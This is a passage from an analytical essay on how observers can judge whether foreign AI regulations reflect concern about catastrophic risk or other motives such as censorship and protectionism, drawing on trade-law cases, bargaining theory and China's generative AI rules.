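States that want to reassure a rival have reason to choose misleading labels. Yoder gives the example of Nazi Germany, which played down its aggression in the 1930s by telling Britain and France that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. A state with hostile aims can also attribute its cooperative acts to the issues its rival cares about most. By the same logic, a government that tests chatbots for forbidden opinions has reason to describe the tests as protection against catastrophe if foreigners value such protection. In Chinese, it may not need to choose a label, because *anquan* covers both purposes.

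Governments have relabelled content and trade rules as safety or security measures before. Russia introduced a national blacklist of websites in a 2012 child-protection law, and by 2014 officials were using wider blocking powers against opposition news sites. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally, on grounds of national security.

Labels can also hide concern. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that earlier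 officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, in effect accusing them of false labelling. The renamed centre still had instructions to assess AI systems for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

The lists of dangers that staff were to test for were better evidence of the two governments' concerns than the new names. Both lists still included weapons capable of mass harm, but a foreign observer who followed only the names would have concluded that both governments had stopped worrying. The United States had also changed its actual policy. The president had revoked the 2023 executive order, and the centre's new tasks included resisting foreign regulation of American companies. The new name may have helped the testing work survive under an administration hostile to the word "safety", but the renaming alone doesn't show that this was its purpose.

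Climate policy shows the same pressure from domestic audiences. *Carbon Copy* (Ingles, Sun and Tingley, 2024) describes several American bills that would charge importers for the emissions from making their goods. The bills' sponsors presented them largely as a way to compete with China. Senator Bill Cassidy said that it made no sense to let China pollute freely while its exports displaced American jobs, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse promised American companies a competitive advantage. In a survey by the think tank Third Way, cited in the paper, more than 80 per cent of voters found it convincing that such a charge would support low-carbon American manufacturers. To observers in China, arguments that appeal to American voters in this way will look like an admission of protectionism.

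A government may also deliberately hide its concern from foreigners. Yoder contrasts reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which states exaggerate how far apart they are to win concessions. A government that fears an AI catastrophe but is negotiating over chip exports may not want to appear eager for a slowdown, because the other side would demand more in return. It might then describe its safety tests as quality control for industry. Observers therefore need to know what a state currently wants from them to judge which way its labels are likely to mislead.

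### How people explain what a rival does

Observers may misjudge a government's rules even if the government labels them honestly. In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people give a cause less credit for an effect when other plausible causes are also present. He called this the discounting principle, using "discounting" more broadly than Khemlani and Oppenheimer, for any reduction in the credit given to a cause. He also proposed an augmentation principle, that people see an act as more revealing of the actor if the actor faced costs or risks in performing it. Together the two principles resemble the theory of costly signals.

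People often make too little allowance for other possible causes of what someone says or does. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writers' real opinions on a scale from 10 to 70. Even when participants were told that the writer had been assigned a side, which made the essay weak evidence of the writer's opinion, they rated the writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and the writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23. An official who ignores a second possible cause, as Fischhoff and Shaklee's participants did, will take too many foreign laws as proof of concern about catastrophic risk.

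Observers may make the opposite error with rivals. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute a state's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to its circumstances. If an adversary stands firm in a crisis, officials conclude that it is resolute, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice this time. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but can hardly lose one. The pattern reverses for allies because officials want them to stand firm, so an ally can become known as unreliable but seldom as steadfast. Mercer tested the argument on three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911.

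Mercer wrote about military resolve, so applying the argument to AI rules is again an inference. If a rival took the welcome step of adopting a testing law, the observer would attribute it to censors, a trade dispute or foreign pressure. If the rival declined to adopt one, the observer would conclude that it doesn't care about catastrophe. The rival's decisions about rules could then lower the observer's estimate of its concern but never raise it.

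Other scholars dispute how far Mercer's argument holds. Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reported in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a country's past conduct in disputes was closely related to whether others later started disputes with it. That would be hard to explain if governments learned nothing from one another's retreats. They also argued that crises are a poor place to look for such learning, because states have usually taken reputations into account before a crisis begins.

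Officials may not look at rules at all. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), her book on British and American officials, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied on vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and on evidence that fit their existing views. Reagan, for example, gave great weight to his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions in Africa. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

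If officials still work in this way, a president will judge a rival's fear of AI from personal conversations with its leader, and the intelligence services will count chips and data centres. A president is unlikely to find the clauses of a domestic law interesting, and they are not the kind of capability that intelligence services measure. An observer could therefore miss a diagnostic provision, even without any bias against the rival, because nobody had the job of looking for it.

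### Climate policy or protectionism? The carbon border levy

The European Union's carbon border levy is a useful comparison because it has an honourable stated purpose and an obvious alternative motive. EU producers pay for their emissions, so a steelmaker might move abroad to avoid the charge and emit just as much there. The levy, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, charges importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser a corresponding price. This discourages companies from moving their emissions elsewhere and also shields European producers from cheaper competitors.

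The closest evidence on how foreigners judge the EU's motive comes from *Perception of the Planned EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism in Asia Pacific*, a study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Between November 2020 and January 2021, the research company GlobeScan interviewed 70 experts from universities, companies, governments and non-governmental organisations for about 45 minutes each. At least eight experts spoke about each of the eight countries covered, which were Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand.

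Many of the experts initially saw the levy as a unilateral protectionist measure. This view was strongest in India, where they also described the levy as discriminatory towards developing countries and contrary to international law. They expected China to oppose it, but less strongly if the EU recognised China's own carbon market as equivalent. They said a dispute with the EU over palm oil would affect Indonesia's reaction. They expected little resistance in South Korea, and little in Singapore if the levy was fair and complied with international rules.

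These answers don't show what share of foreign officials believed the EU was acting for the climate. The interviews were open-ended, and the interviewers found some of the experts through recommendations from others. Many answers were predictions of how a country would react. The experts agreed that most people in their countries knew little about the levy. The EU had not yet published its proposal, so the charge of protectionism came before anyone could check the details.

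One of those details, that importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, should have weakened the charge. Ingles and colleagues point out that the levy would raise no money if every exporting country charged at least as much for carbon as the EU does. A government that only wanted to protect its steelmakers would have little reason to allow the deduction, although the EU also had to consider world trade rules.

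Larger surveys have mostly measured support for the levy. Bayer and Schaffer (2024), in *Distributional Consequences Shape Public Support for the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, questioned 3,500 people in Germany, 2,512 in Hungary and 2,500 each in Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They found that people had not yet formed clear opinions. According to Ingles and colleagues, presenting the levy in this study as promoting climate action or as impeding trade made little difference. Telling people that imported goods would cost more reduced support, and telling them about benefits for domestic jobs partly offset the drop. Large price increases also reduced support in Ingles and colleagues' own two surveys from 2024, which asked Americans about a possible American levy.

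The experiment does not show whether participants believed either description, because people can support or oppose a foreign government's policy whatever they think of its motive. Participants may have accepted that the levy was climate policy but cared more about prices, or they may have dismissed the framing as propaganda. Official reactions are also hard to interpret. In April 2021 ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China called the planned levy discriminatory, but their countries' exporters stood to pay it, so the ministers had a reason to object regardless of what they thought of the EU's motive.

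The EU noticed that foreigners took the levy for trade policy and tried to change their minds. Ariadne, a German research project on energy policy, reports that the EU's diplomatic service was among the bodies involved. European diplomats focused on explaining the levy's technical workings, and presented its terms to other countries as fixed while the member states were still negotiating them. Ariadne judges that keeping politics out of the talks helped overcome some of the resistance. Foreign governments may have softened because they understood the levy better or because they had given up hope of changing it, and neither would mean they had come to believe the EU was sincere.

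The findings apply only partly to AI rules. The levy charges foreign exporters directly, whereas a rule for domestic AI companies may cost foreigners nothing, so it should provoke less hostility. But most governments accept that climate change is dangerous, while many doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. A foreign official who thinks the danger is imaginary will find it harder to believe that anyone would regulate because of it. The influence of earlier disputes seems more likely to carry over. If Indonesians judge a carbon levy by what happened to their palm oil, Chinese officials may well judge an American AI safety rule by what happened to their chip imports.

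The experts said that the EU could avoid looking protectionist by spending the levy's revenue on helping developing countries cut emissions. This advice fits the model from the first section, because spending the revenue that way would reduce *m*, the value of everything the levy brings the EU apart from its declared purpose. A state that wanted to convince foreigners that its AI rules were meant for safety could likewise give up a side benefit, for example by letting foreign laboratories carry out the required tests.

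### When scepticism is the correct response

Bayes' rule often requires observers to discount an ambiguous act, so discounting does not by itself show that they are too cynical or ought to give rivals more credit. In the earlier example, a testing rule from a state known to censor chatbots justified raising the probability that the state was concerned about catastrophic risk only from 0.30 to 0.35.

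Even the asymmetry that Mercer described can arise without bias. In the same example, the absence of a testing rule lowers the observer's belief from 0.30 to 0.15, about three times as much as the rule's presence raises it. Few states with both motives would lack the rule, so the observer learns more from its absence than from its presence.

Strategic behaviour strengthens the case for scepticism, since a rising state may be cooperating only until it is stronger. Yoder still thinks partial reassurance is possible. For example, the observer could maintain limited opposition whatever the other state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to respond less strongly to data that others can manipulate. In both cases the observer gives up some responsiveness in return for more reliable evidence.

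Correct scepticism has limits, which a biased observer would exceed. Before the state decides, the observer in the example expects the rule with probability 0.77. The observer's estimate will rise to 0.35 if the state adopts the rule and fall to 0.15 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 0.30, as Bayes' rule requires. An observer who stays at 0.30 after the rule and drops to 0.15 without it has an average of about 0.27. This observer expects to become more suspicious before the state has decided anything, and so should already be more suspicious.

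Small revisions also accumulate. If a censoring state adopts ten rules like this one, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, and makes each choice separately, an observer's probability that the state is concerned should rise from 0.30 to 0.79. An observer following the pattern Mercer described would explain away each rule and stay at 0.30. In practice the choices would seldom be separate, since the same censors might have written all ten rules, so the right probability would usually lie between these two figures.

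## Tests for finding the motive behind a rule

Judges often have to decide whether a rule with a respectable justification serves some other purpose. A city may defend a ban as a health measure when its real target is an unpopular church, and a country may say that a liquor tax discourages drinking when it mainly protects local distillers. Officials seldom admit these motives, so courts and trade tribunals infer them from the rule and the events around it. An observer of foreign AI rules can use the same methods, along with others from economics and the study of diplomacy. The observer's task is easier in one respect, because it only requires revising a probability rather than deciding whether to uphold the rule.

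### Fit between the rule and its stated aim

In April 1987 a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida. Santeria is a religion that has animal sacrifice as one of its main forms of devotion. The city council called an emergency session in June, and by the end of September it had passed four ordinances that made the sacrifices illegal. The city said it wanted to protect public health and prevent cruelty to animals. In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the ordinances were unconstitutional.

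The Court compared what the ordinances covered with what the city's aims required, and found large gaps. Residents could still fish, hunt, poison rats and put down stray dogs. Hunters could take carcasses home and eat the meat without an inspection. Restaurants could still produce garbage that, according to trial testimony, was just as hazardous as the remains of sacrifices. The ordinances also banned more than those aims required. The city's lawyer conceded that a Santeria sacrifice would be illegal even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse, where hygiene was not a problem. The ordinances restricted almost nobody except Santeria worshippers.

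An observer can make the same comparison for an AI rule. Suppose a state says its testing rule exists to prevent catastrophe. If the rule covers every chatbot open to the public, including weak ones, but exempts frontier models that companies use only internally, its coverage depends on public access rather than danger. That points towards content control or consumer protection as the motive. China's rules for generative AI have roughly this shape. A rule that covered every model above some level of capability, whether or not the public could use it, would point towards concern about catastrophe.

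Gaps in a rule are weaker evidence of a hidden motive than they look, because every law leaves something out. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes flavoured with clove and other additives, to deter young smokers, but allowed menthol. When Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the central question was how imported clove cigarettes compared with American menthol ones, as Du recounts in *‘Treatment No Less Favourable’ and the Future of National Treatment Obligation*. The United States argued that a menthol ban would burden the health system with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. It lost the case, but a government could sincerely want to stop children smoking and still be unwilling to confront millions of adult smokers. The menthol exemption shows that there were limits to what the government would do for its stated aim, but not that the aim was a pretence.

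### Structure of the rule

WTO members may not tax imports more heavily than competing domestic products in order to protect domestic producers. In the early 1990s, panels judging such disputes began to ask directly what a measure's aims were. According to Du's *Taking Stock* (2015), the WTO soon abandoned this approach because a measure's aim may be impossible to discern, it may have several aims with no obvious way to decide which one counts, and the complaining country would have had to prove what another government wanted. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, proposed a substitute in *Japan* (1996), a case about Japanese liquor taxes. It said that a tribunal can usually discern whether a measure is protective from its "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure".

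The method is clearest in a later case about Chile's tax on spirits. The European Communities complained that the tax favoured pisco, a Chilean spirit that is usually weaker than imported whisky, gin or rum. The law set the rate by alcohol content alone and didn't mention pisco or the origin of any drink. In *Chile* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body looked at which drinks fell on each side of the steps in the tax rate.

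| Alcohol content | Tax rate | Drinks in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 35° or less | 27 per cent | About 75 per cent of Chilean production, with about half of all production at exactly 35° |
| Between 35° and 39° | Rises by 4 percentage points per degree | About 5 per cent of all spirits on the market |
| More than 39° | 47 per cent | About 95 per cent of imports |

A tax designed to discourage drinking would presumably rise steadily with the strength of the drink. Chile's alcohol tax was flat up to the strength of ordinary pisco, rose steeply over a range of strengths at which almost nothing was sold, and was flat again at the strength of most imports.

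Chile replied that 63 per cent of the spirits in the top bracket were Chilean, so the burden fell mainly on its own producers. This figure is compatible with the ones in the table because Chile imported few spirits. To use invented numbers, if the market had 1,000 Chilean bottles and 120 imported ones, and 200 of the Chilean bottles and 114 of the imported ones were stronger than 39°, Chilean bottles would make up 64 per cent of the top bracket. But only 20 per cent of Chilean bottles would be in it, compared with 95 per cent of imports. The Appellate Body considered the second comparison more important. It added that imports may have been low partly because of earlier protection, and that Chile should not benefit from that protection.

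Chile also listed four aims: to maintain revenue, remove the old distinctions between types of spirit, discourage drinking and avoid burdening the poor. It declined to explain how the steps in the tax served any of them. The Appellate Body held that merely stating the aims did not rebut the evidence from the tax's structure, and Chile lost.

For an AI rule, the observer should find each threshold and work out which companies fall on either side. A threshold just above the largest domestic model, with no technical reason for the number, suggests that the motive is industrial protection. Duties that increase with a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks suggest concern about catastrophe. The observer need not wait for market effects. Du notes that the Appellate Body now tells panels to look at a measure's expected operation, and that they can do so without evidence of its actual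 effects.

The test can mislead when domestic and foreign companies differ for innocent reasons. If a country's companies trail the frontier, any threshold aimed at the most dangerous models will fall mostly on foreign companies, as Chile's top rate did. The uneven burden is then poor evidence of motive. The government's motive is clearer if it raises the threshold when one of its own companies is about to cross it.

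### Refusal of a less discriminatory alternative

The U.S. Supreme Court took the needless breadth of Hialeah's ordinances as evidence that their purpose was to suppress Santeria sacrifices. The city could have regulated how people disposed of carcasses, or how they kept and killed animals, whatever their religion. The trial court had accepted the city's argument that these narrower rules would be unenforceable because Santeria worshippers practised in secret, but the Supreme Court doubted that the city could police sacrifices in private if it couldn't police dumping in public.

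A similar argument about enforcement succeeded at the WTO. In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of most seal products, on the grounds that many Europeans found seal hunting cruel. Canada and Norway proposed that the EU instead admit products certified as coming from humanely killed seals. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that this was not a realistic alternative, since monitoring hunts on remote ice would be very difficult and certification might do less for seal welfare.

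The two cases differ in whether the alternative would have worked as well, and an observer has to answer the same question about AI rules. Suppose a state requires foreign companies to keep their frontier models on servers inside its borders so that inspectors can test them. A foreign company offers to let inspectors test its model through a secure connection instead. If this would work as well and the state refuses, the refusal suggests that the motive is digital sovereignty or industrial protection. If inspectors could not be sure that the company was showing them the model it actually used, a government worried about catastrophic risk would refuse too.

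Governments also choose clumsy rules for reasons unrelated to either motive. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the example of petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. A single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. Yandle first assumed that regulators needed lessons in economics, but found that many of them already knew the subject. They chose uniform rules for their own benefit, because such rules leave less room for mistakes, are easier to enforce and look fair. The existence of an alternative that was cheaper for companies but harder for officials to administer is therefore weak evidence of motive, and it is weaker still if nobody proposed that alternative at the time.

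### Who lobbied for the rule

Yandle's article is better known for its theory of political alliances. In its example, Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because illegal sellers do better when the legal ones are shut. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profit. Yandle had noticed at work that companies did not always oppose costly regulations, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

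Campaigners may support an AI licensing law because they fear a catastrophe, while large developers may support it because small competitors can't afford to comply. If the large domestic companies supported a rule and their smaller or foreign rivals opposed it, that is evidence of a protectionist motive. If the leading domestic companies fought the rule and the government passed it anyway, that is evidence of some public purpose, because a protectionist government would have had no reason to accept the political damage. That purpose could be consumer protection or content control as easily as concern about catastrophe.

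The best direct evidence on AI lobbying suggests that companies have more often tried to weaken rules than to strengthen them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. Most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak or absent, whereas most discussion of capture in AI concerns established companies that want strict rules to keep out competitors. One described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power at which its duties for advanced models begin. Asked how companies exert influence, interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy in 13.

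If the interviewees were right, a strict clause in an AI law has probably survived industry opposition, so the bootlegger explanation should start out less probable than Yandle's theory alone would suggest. But Wei and colleagues recorded experts' fears and observations, and did not measure how lobbying changed any law. They interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and mainly concerned the United States, where most interviewees did not think companies had already captured AI policy.

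Finding a bootlegger is also less informative than it seems, because most laws have one. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another former regulator, calls the phenomenon universal and reports that the winning moral arguments can vary dramatically between administrations. A company that wants protection from competitors may therefore support a safety law under one president and a law against Chinese technology under another. If the campaigners needed such companies to pass the rule, it may disappear once the companies stop profiting from it.

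### Which agency administers the rule

A government usually gives a rule to officials who can carry it out, so its choice of agency is a clue to the rule's purpose. A consumer regulator knows how to deal with deceptive products, and a media regulator knows how to remove forbidden opinions, but neither is likely to employ people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If the government gives a testing rule to a laboratory that employs such people, that is evidence that concern about catastrophe was a motive.

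Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state concerned about catastrophic risk would put a technical laboratory in charge of the rule with probability 0.4 and its internet censors with probability 0.5, while for an unconcerned state the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. An observer who starts with a 0.35 probability that the state is concerned should raise it to 0.68 if the laboratory is in charge, but lower it only to 0.28 if the censors are. The second change is small because many concerned states would use the censors too.

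Observers can also look at what the agency with the most relevant expertise thought of the rule. In 2018 the US imposed tariffs on steel on national-security grounds, following an investigation by the Commerce Department. The defence secretary, James Mattis, agreed in a memo that unfairly traded imports were a security problem, but wrote that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American steel production and could still get what they required. He also worried about the effect on allies. If the officials responsible for dealing with a danger doubt that a measure against it is needed, the stated purpose is less likely to be the real motive.

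The agency's formal mission may be a poor guide to how it behaves. Yandle cites research finding that the FTC was less likely to take action against companies based in the districts of the congressmen who oversaw it. He also lists competition with other agencies as one influence on how much an agency regulates. A ministry may therefore have won control of AI policy in a budget fight unrelated to the rule's purpose. But once it has control, it will tend to apply the rule to the problems it knows, so the test often predicts enforcement better than it identifies the original motive.

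### Which parts the state drops first

A state that values a law for several reasons doesn't have to rank them until the law becomes burdensome. Suppose a law requires both pathogen tests and tests for forbidden opinions. A concerned state and a censoring state both place some value on each kind of test, and each state keeps a test as long as the test's value to that state exceeds its burden.

| State | Value of pathogen tests | Value of opinion tests | Keeps at a cost of 4 each | Keeps at a cost of 7 each |
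|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 9 | 6 | Both | Pathogen tests |
| Censoring | 5 | 9 | Both | Opinion tests |

When the burden of regulating is low, the two states have identical laws, so an observer would learn nothing from reading them. If the burden rises, the laws differ in the part the observer cares about. It might rise because of a recession, a shortage of inspectors, a lawsuit or a rival's progress.

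In the seal dispute, the EU's ban had an exception for small hunts that control seal numbers to protect fish stocks, and it mostly served hunters in EU countries. After the WTO ruling made the existing law harder to defend, the EU removed this exception in 2015 and kept the ban. A government that cared only about its own hunters would have done the reverse. Similarly, when the British government narrowed its AI institute's focus in 2025, it kept the work on weapons and dropped the work on bias, which suggests that it valued the weapons work more.

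The order in which a state drops tests depends on their costs as well as on the state's values. If the cost of pathogen tests rose to 10 while that of opinion tests rose only to 5, the concerned state in the table would drop the pathogen tests and look just like a censor. This is a realistic worry, because people who can run pathogen tests are scarcer than people who can read chatbot transcripts. A change of government also makes it harder to infer the motive behind the original rule. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, observers learned what his administration valued, but little about the values of the administration that wrote the order.

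### Consistency with the state's past demands

States tell each other what they want, often in private, and observers can compare their later behaviour with what they said. Joseph, in *Explaining Peace in a Complex and Uncertain World* (2018), assumes that a great power may be driven by security, prosperity, status or something else, and that each motive leads to different priorities. If China wants to restore its historical borders, it will care most about Taiwan. If it wants revenge, it will try to harm past enemies such as Japan. In Joseph's account, a rising power explains its motive through private diplomacy, and the declining power uses the explanation as a benchmark. The explanation is easy to give, but it commits the rising power to a pattern of behaviour that others can check.

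Joseph tested this with 93 foreign policy experts in a simulated assessment of an emerging threat for the US National Security Council. He randomly varied what the foreign state had said and where it had intervened militarily. The experts trusted the state when its interventions matched its diplomacy and distrusted it otherwise. He also traced British assessments of the Soviet Union between 1941 and 1946 through 6,000 declassified documents.

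An observer can compare a domestic AI rule with what the state has asked for in international negotiations. If the state has spent years asking others to limit dangerous capabilities and then limits them at home, concern about catastrophe explains both. If it has asked only for access to foreign chips and markets, a sudden safety law fits its record poorly, and the observer should look more closely at which companies benefit.

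Joseph's experiment shows what makes experts trust a state, but not whether that trust is justified. A state with time to plan can make demands that match the motive it wants others to see. Consistent demands may also show that a state has a single stable purpose without showing which one, since fear of catastrophe and a wish to slow a competitor could lead to the same demands.

Trade law is stricter about using a state's record against it. The panel in the Chilean case had noted that the new tax followed earlier ones that openly discriminated against imports, and Chile complained that this amounted to "once a thief always a thief". The WTO Appellate Body agreed that the panel had erred, because such reasoning comes close to presuming bad faith. An observer need not presume good faith and may use the record, but should count it only once. If the observer's starting probability already reflects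 a history of protectionism, lowering it again because the new rule fits that history counts the same evidence twice.

### Measures with several purposes

These tests are harder to apply when a rule has several purposes. The EU's ban on seal products exempted those from traditional Inuit hunts and from small hunts that protected fish stocks. Neither exception improved seal welfare, and Norway argued that the law had several objectives. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's view that the main objective was to respond to public moral concern about seals, and that the exceptions accommodated other interests. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals.

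The EU still lost part of the case because of how it had designed and applied the Inuit exception. The criteria were so vague that products from hunts that were really commercial might qualify. The EU had also done more to help the Inuit of Greenland, a Danish territory, use the exception than to help the Inuit of Canada. Neither concern for seals nor for the Inuit could explain that difference.

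Observers can follow the same steps with an AI law by identifying its main purpose, setting aside any departures that its other declared purposes explain, and concentrating on those that remain. Suppose a safety law exempts university researchers, but only if they use domestic cloud providers. A wish to support science would explain the exemption but not the cloud condition. The condition suggests a sovereignty or industrial protection motive, but the safety tests elsewhere in the law may still reflect sincere concern about safety, in which case a single verdict on the whole law would be wrong about one part.

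This approach still requires the observer to decide which purpose is the main one, one of the difficulties that led the WTO to stop asking about aims directly. It also doesn't measure how much more one purpose matters than another. A foreign government deciding whether to slow its own AI programme would want to know that, and would have to look at what the regulating state gives up when costs rise.

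### Can a legislature have a motive?

A more basic objection is that the single motive the tests are meant to find doesn't exist. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that a legislature has no single intention, because its members have many intentions and no reliable way to combine them. The result of majority voting can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose three equal factions have the following preferences.

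| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Pathogen tests | Opinion tests | No law |
| Censors | Opinion tests | No law | Pathogen tests |
| Allies of industry | No law | Pathogen tests | Opinion tests |

Two of the three factions prefer pathogen tests to opinion tests, two prefer opinion tests to no law, and two prefer no law to pathogen tests. If they first vote between opinion tests and no law, opinion tests win but then lose to pathogen tests. If they first vote between pathogen tests and no law, pathogen tests lose, and opinion tests then beat having no law. The same factions with the same beliefs can therefore produce either law, depending on who sets the agenda.

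Judges have similar doubts. In the Hialeah case, Justice Kennedy quoted hostile remarks by councillors, one of whom asked what the city could do to prevent the church from opening. Only one other justice joined that part of his opinion. Justice Scalia wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the single motive of a legislative body. He would have struck down the ordinances even if every councillor had acted only to prevent cruelty to animals. The WTO Appellate Body likewise disregards what individual legislators were thinking, because a tribunal has no access to it, and considers only the purposes visible in the measure itself.

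Some scholars think Shepsle's objection goes too far. According to *Lost in Translation*, such arguments depend on unrealistic assumptions, for example that legislators know everything and have unlimited resources for changing the law. Real legislators rarely have time to reopen every vote. *Legislative Intent* (1994), by three American scholars writing jointly as McNollgast, uses the structure of the legislative process to identify what legislators meant. For example, a statement by a member whose vote the bill needed deserves more weight than one by a member whose vote it didn't need. The objection is also weaker for a ministry's rules than for a parliament's laws, because one person can give orders in a ministry.

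A simpler reply is that observers need to predict what a government will do, which they can do without knowing its state of mind. Suppose the three factions have passed the law with pathogen tests, and a foreign government wants to know whether it will last. Two of the three factions would prefer no law to this one, so the tests will survive only while the safety advocates can keep repeal off the agenda. This forecast is useful and doesn't require the legislature to have an intention. For a divided government, concern about catastrophic risk can mean that enough officials believe the risk is serious, and have enough power, for the state to act on that belief despite the sacrifices involved.

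Even given this reply, observers have to consider what caused a rule to be adopted. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* distinguishes between intentions that helped to bring a statute about and an intention that a reader assumes in order to make sense of the text. The second kind may be enough for a judge, since a court mainly needs a coherent reading of the law. But an observer who assumes a safety purpose because it fits the text may find that no powerful official ever held it, and that nobody defends the law's safety tests when they become expensive.

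The table lists the result of each test that would favour each motive.

| Test | Catastrophic-risk concern | Content control | Consumer protection | Digital sovereignty | Industrial protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Covers dangerous models even if the public can't use them | Covers whatever reaches a large audience | Covers products that can harm their users | Covers foreign suppliers of important services | Covers foreign firms but not similar domestic ones |
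| Structure | Duties increase with dangerous capabilities | Duties increase with influence on public opinion | Duties increase with the risk to users | Duties depend on where servers and owners are | Thresholds fall just above domestic firms |
| Refused alternative | Rejects weaker tests but accepts equally good foreign ones | Rejects outside judgement of what models may say | Rejects warnings that leave users at risk | Rejects equally good tests outside its control | Rejects equally good tests that would admit competitors |
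| Lobbying | Safety campaigners in favour, leading developers against | Propaganda and police officials in favour | Consumer groups in favour, app makers against | Ministries that rely on foreign technology in favour | Domestic firms in favour, foreign rivals against |
| Agency | Laboratory able to test for dangerous capabilities | Media or internet regulator | Consumer or product regulator | Digital or defence ministry | Industry or trade ministry |
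| What survives when costs rise | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Filters and tests for forbidden opinions | Warnings and compensation for users | Requirements for local servers and control | Preferences for domestic firms |
| Past demands | Limits on dangerous capabilities | Control over information from abroad | Common standards for protecting users | Control over data and technology at home | Advantages for its own firms |

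## Content control and China's rules for generative AI

China was one of the first countries to write binding rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Foreign analysts disagree about whether these rules, and the technical documents that accompany them, reflect government fear of an AI catastrophe. The obvious rival explanation is content control. The Chinese texts are specific, down to the number of questions a developer must ask a chatbot, so an observer can test them for fit, structure and agency without guessing what officials believe.

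### Rules for services that reach the public

China's basic rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, protect personal information and keep children from becoming addicted. These duties reflect consumer protection as well as content control. None of the 24 articles mentions weapons or a loss of human control over AI.

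Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Filing works like a licence. Officials get access to a model and run their own tests before the public can use it, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

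Suppose one Chinese company offers the public a weak chatbot that discusses the news, while another builds a far more capable model and uses it only in its own laboratories to design proteins. Only the first company has to file, because the duty depends on the model's audience and not its capabilities. A government that wanted to control content would choose this pattern of coverage.

A government may leave something out of one law and deal with it in another, so the exemption for research doesn't prove that China is indifferent to dangerous research. China's trial rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require an expert review of certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. But even these rules also require a review of models that can mobilise public opinion.

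### Thirty-one risks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the details of the security assessment. An appendix lists 31 risks in five categories. Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden material. The minimums differ by category.

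| Category | Listed risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total | Minimum keywords in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | None |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | None |
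| All categories | 31 | | 1,130 | 2,500 |

Between 3 and 8 of the 31 risks (10 to 26 per cent) are political, depending on where the observer draws the line. Three plainly are: subverting state power, endangering national security or the national image, and promoting separatism or social instability. The other five in the same category are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Most governments restrict some of this material, but a censor can stretch "false and harmful information" to cover almost any criticism.

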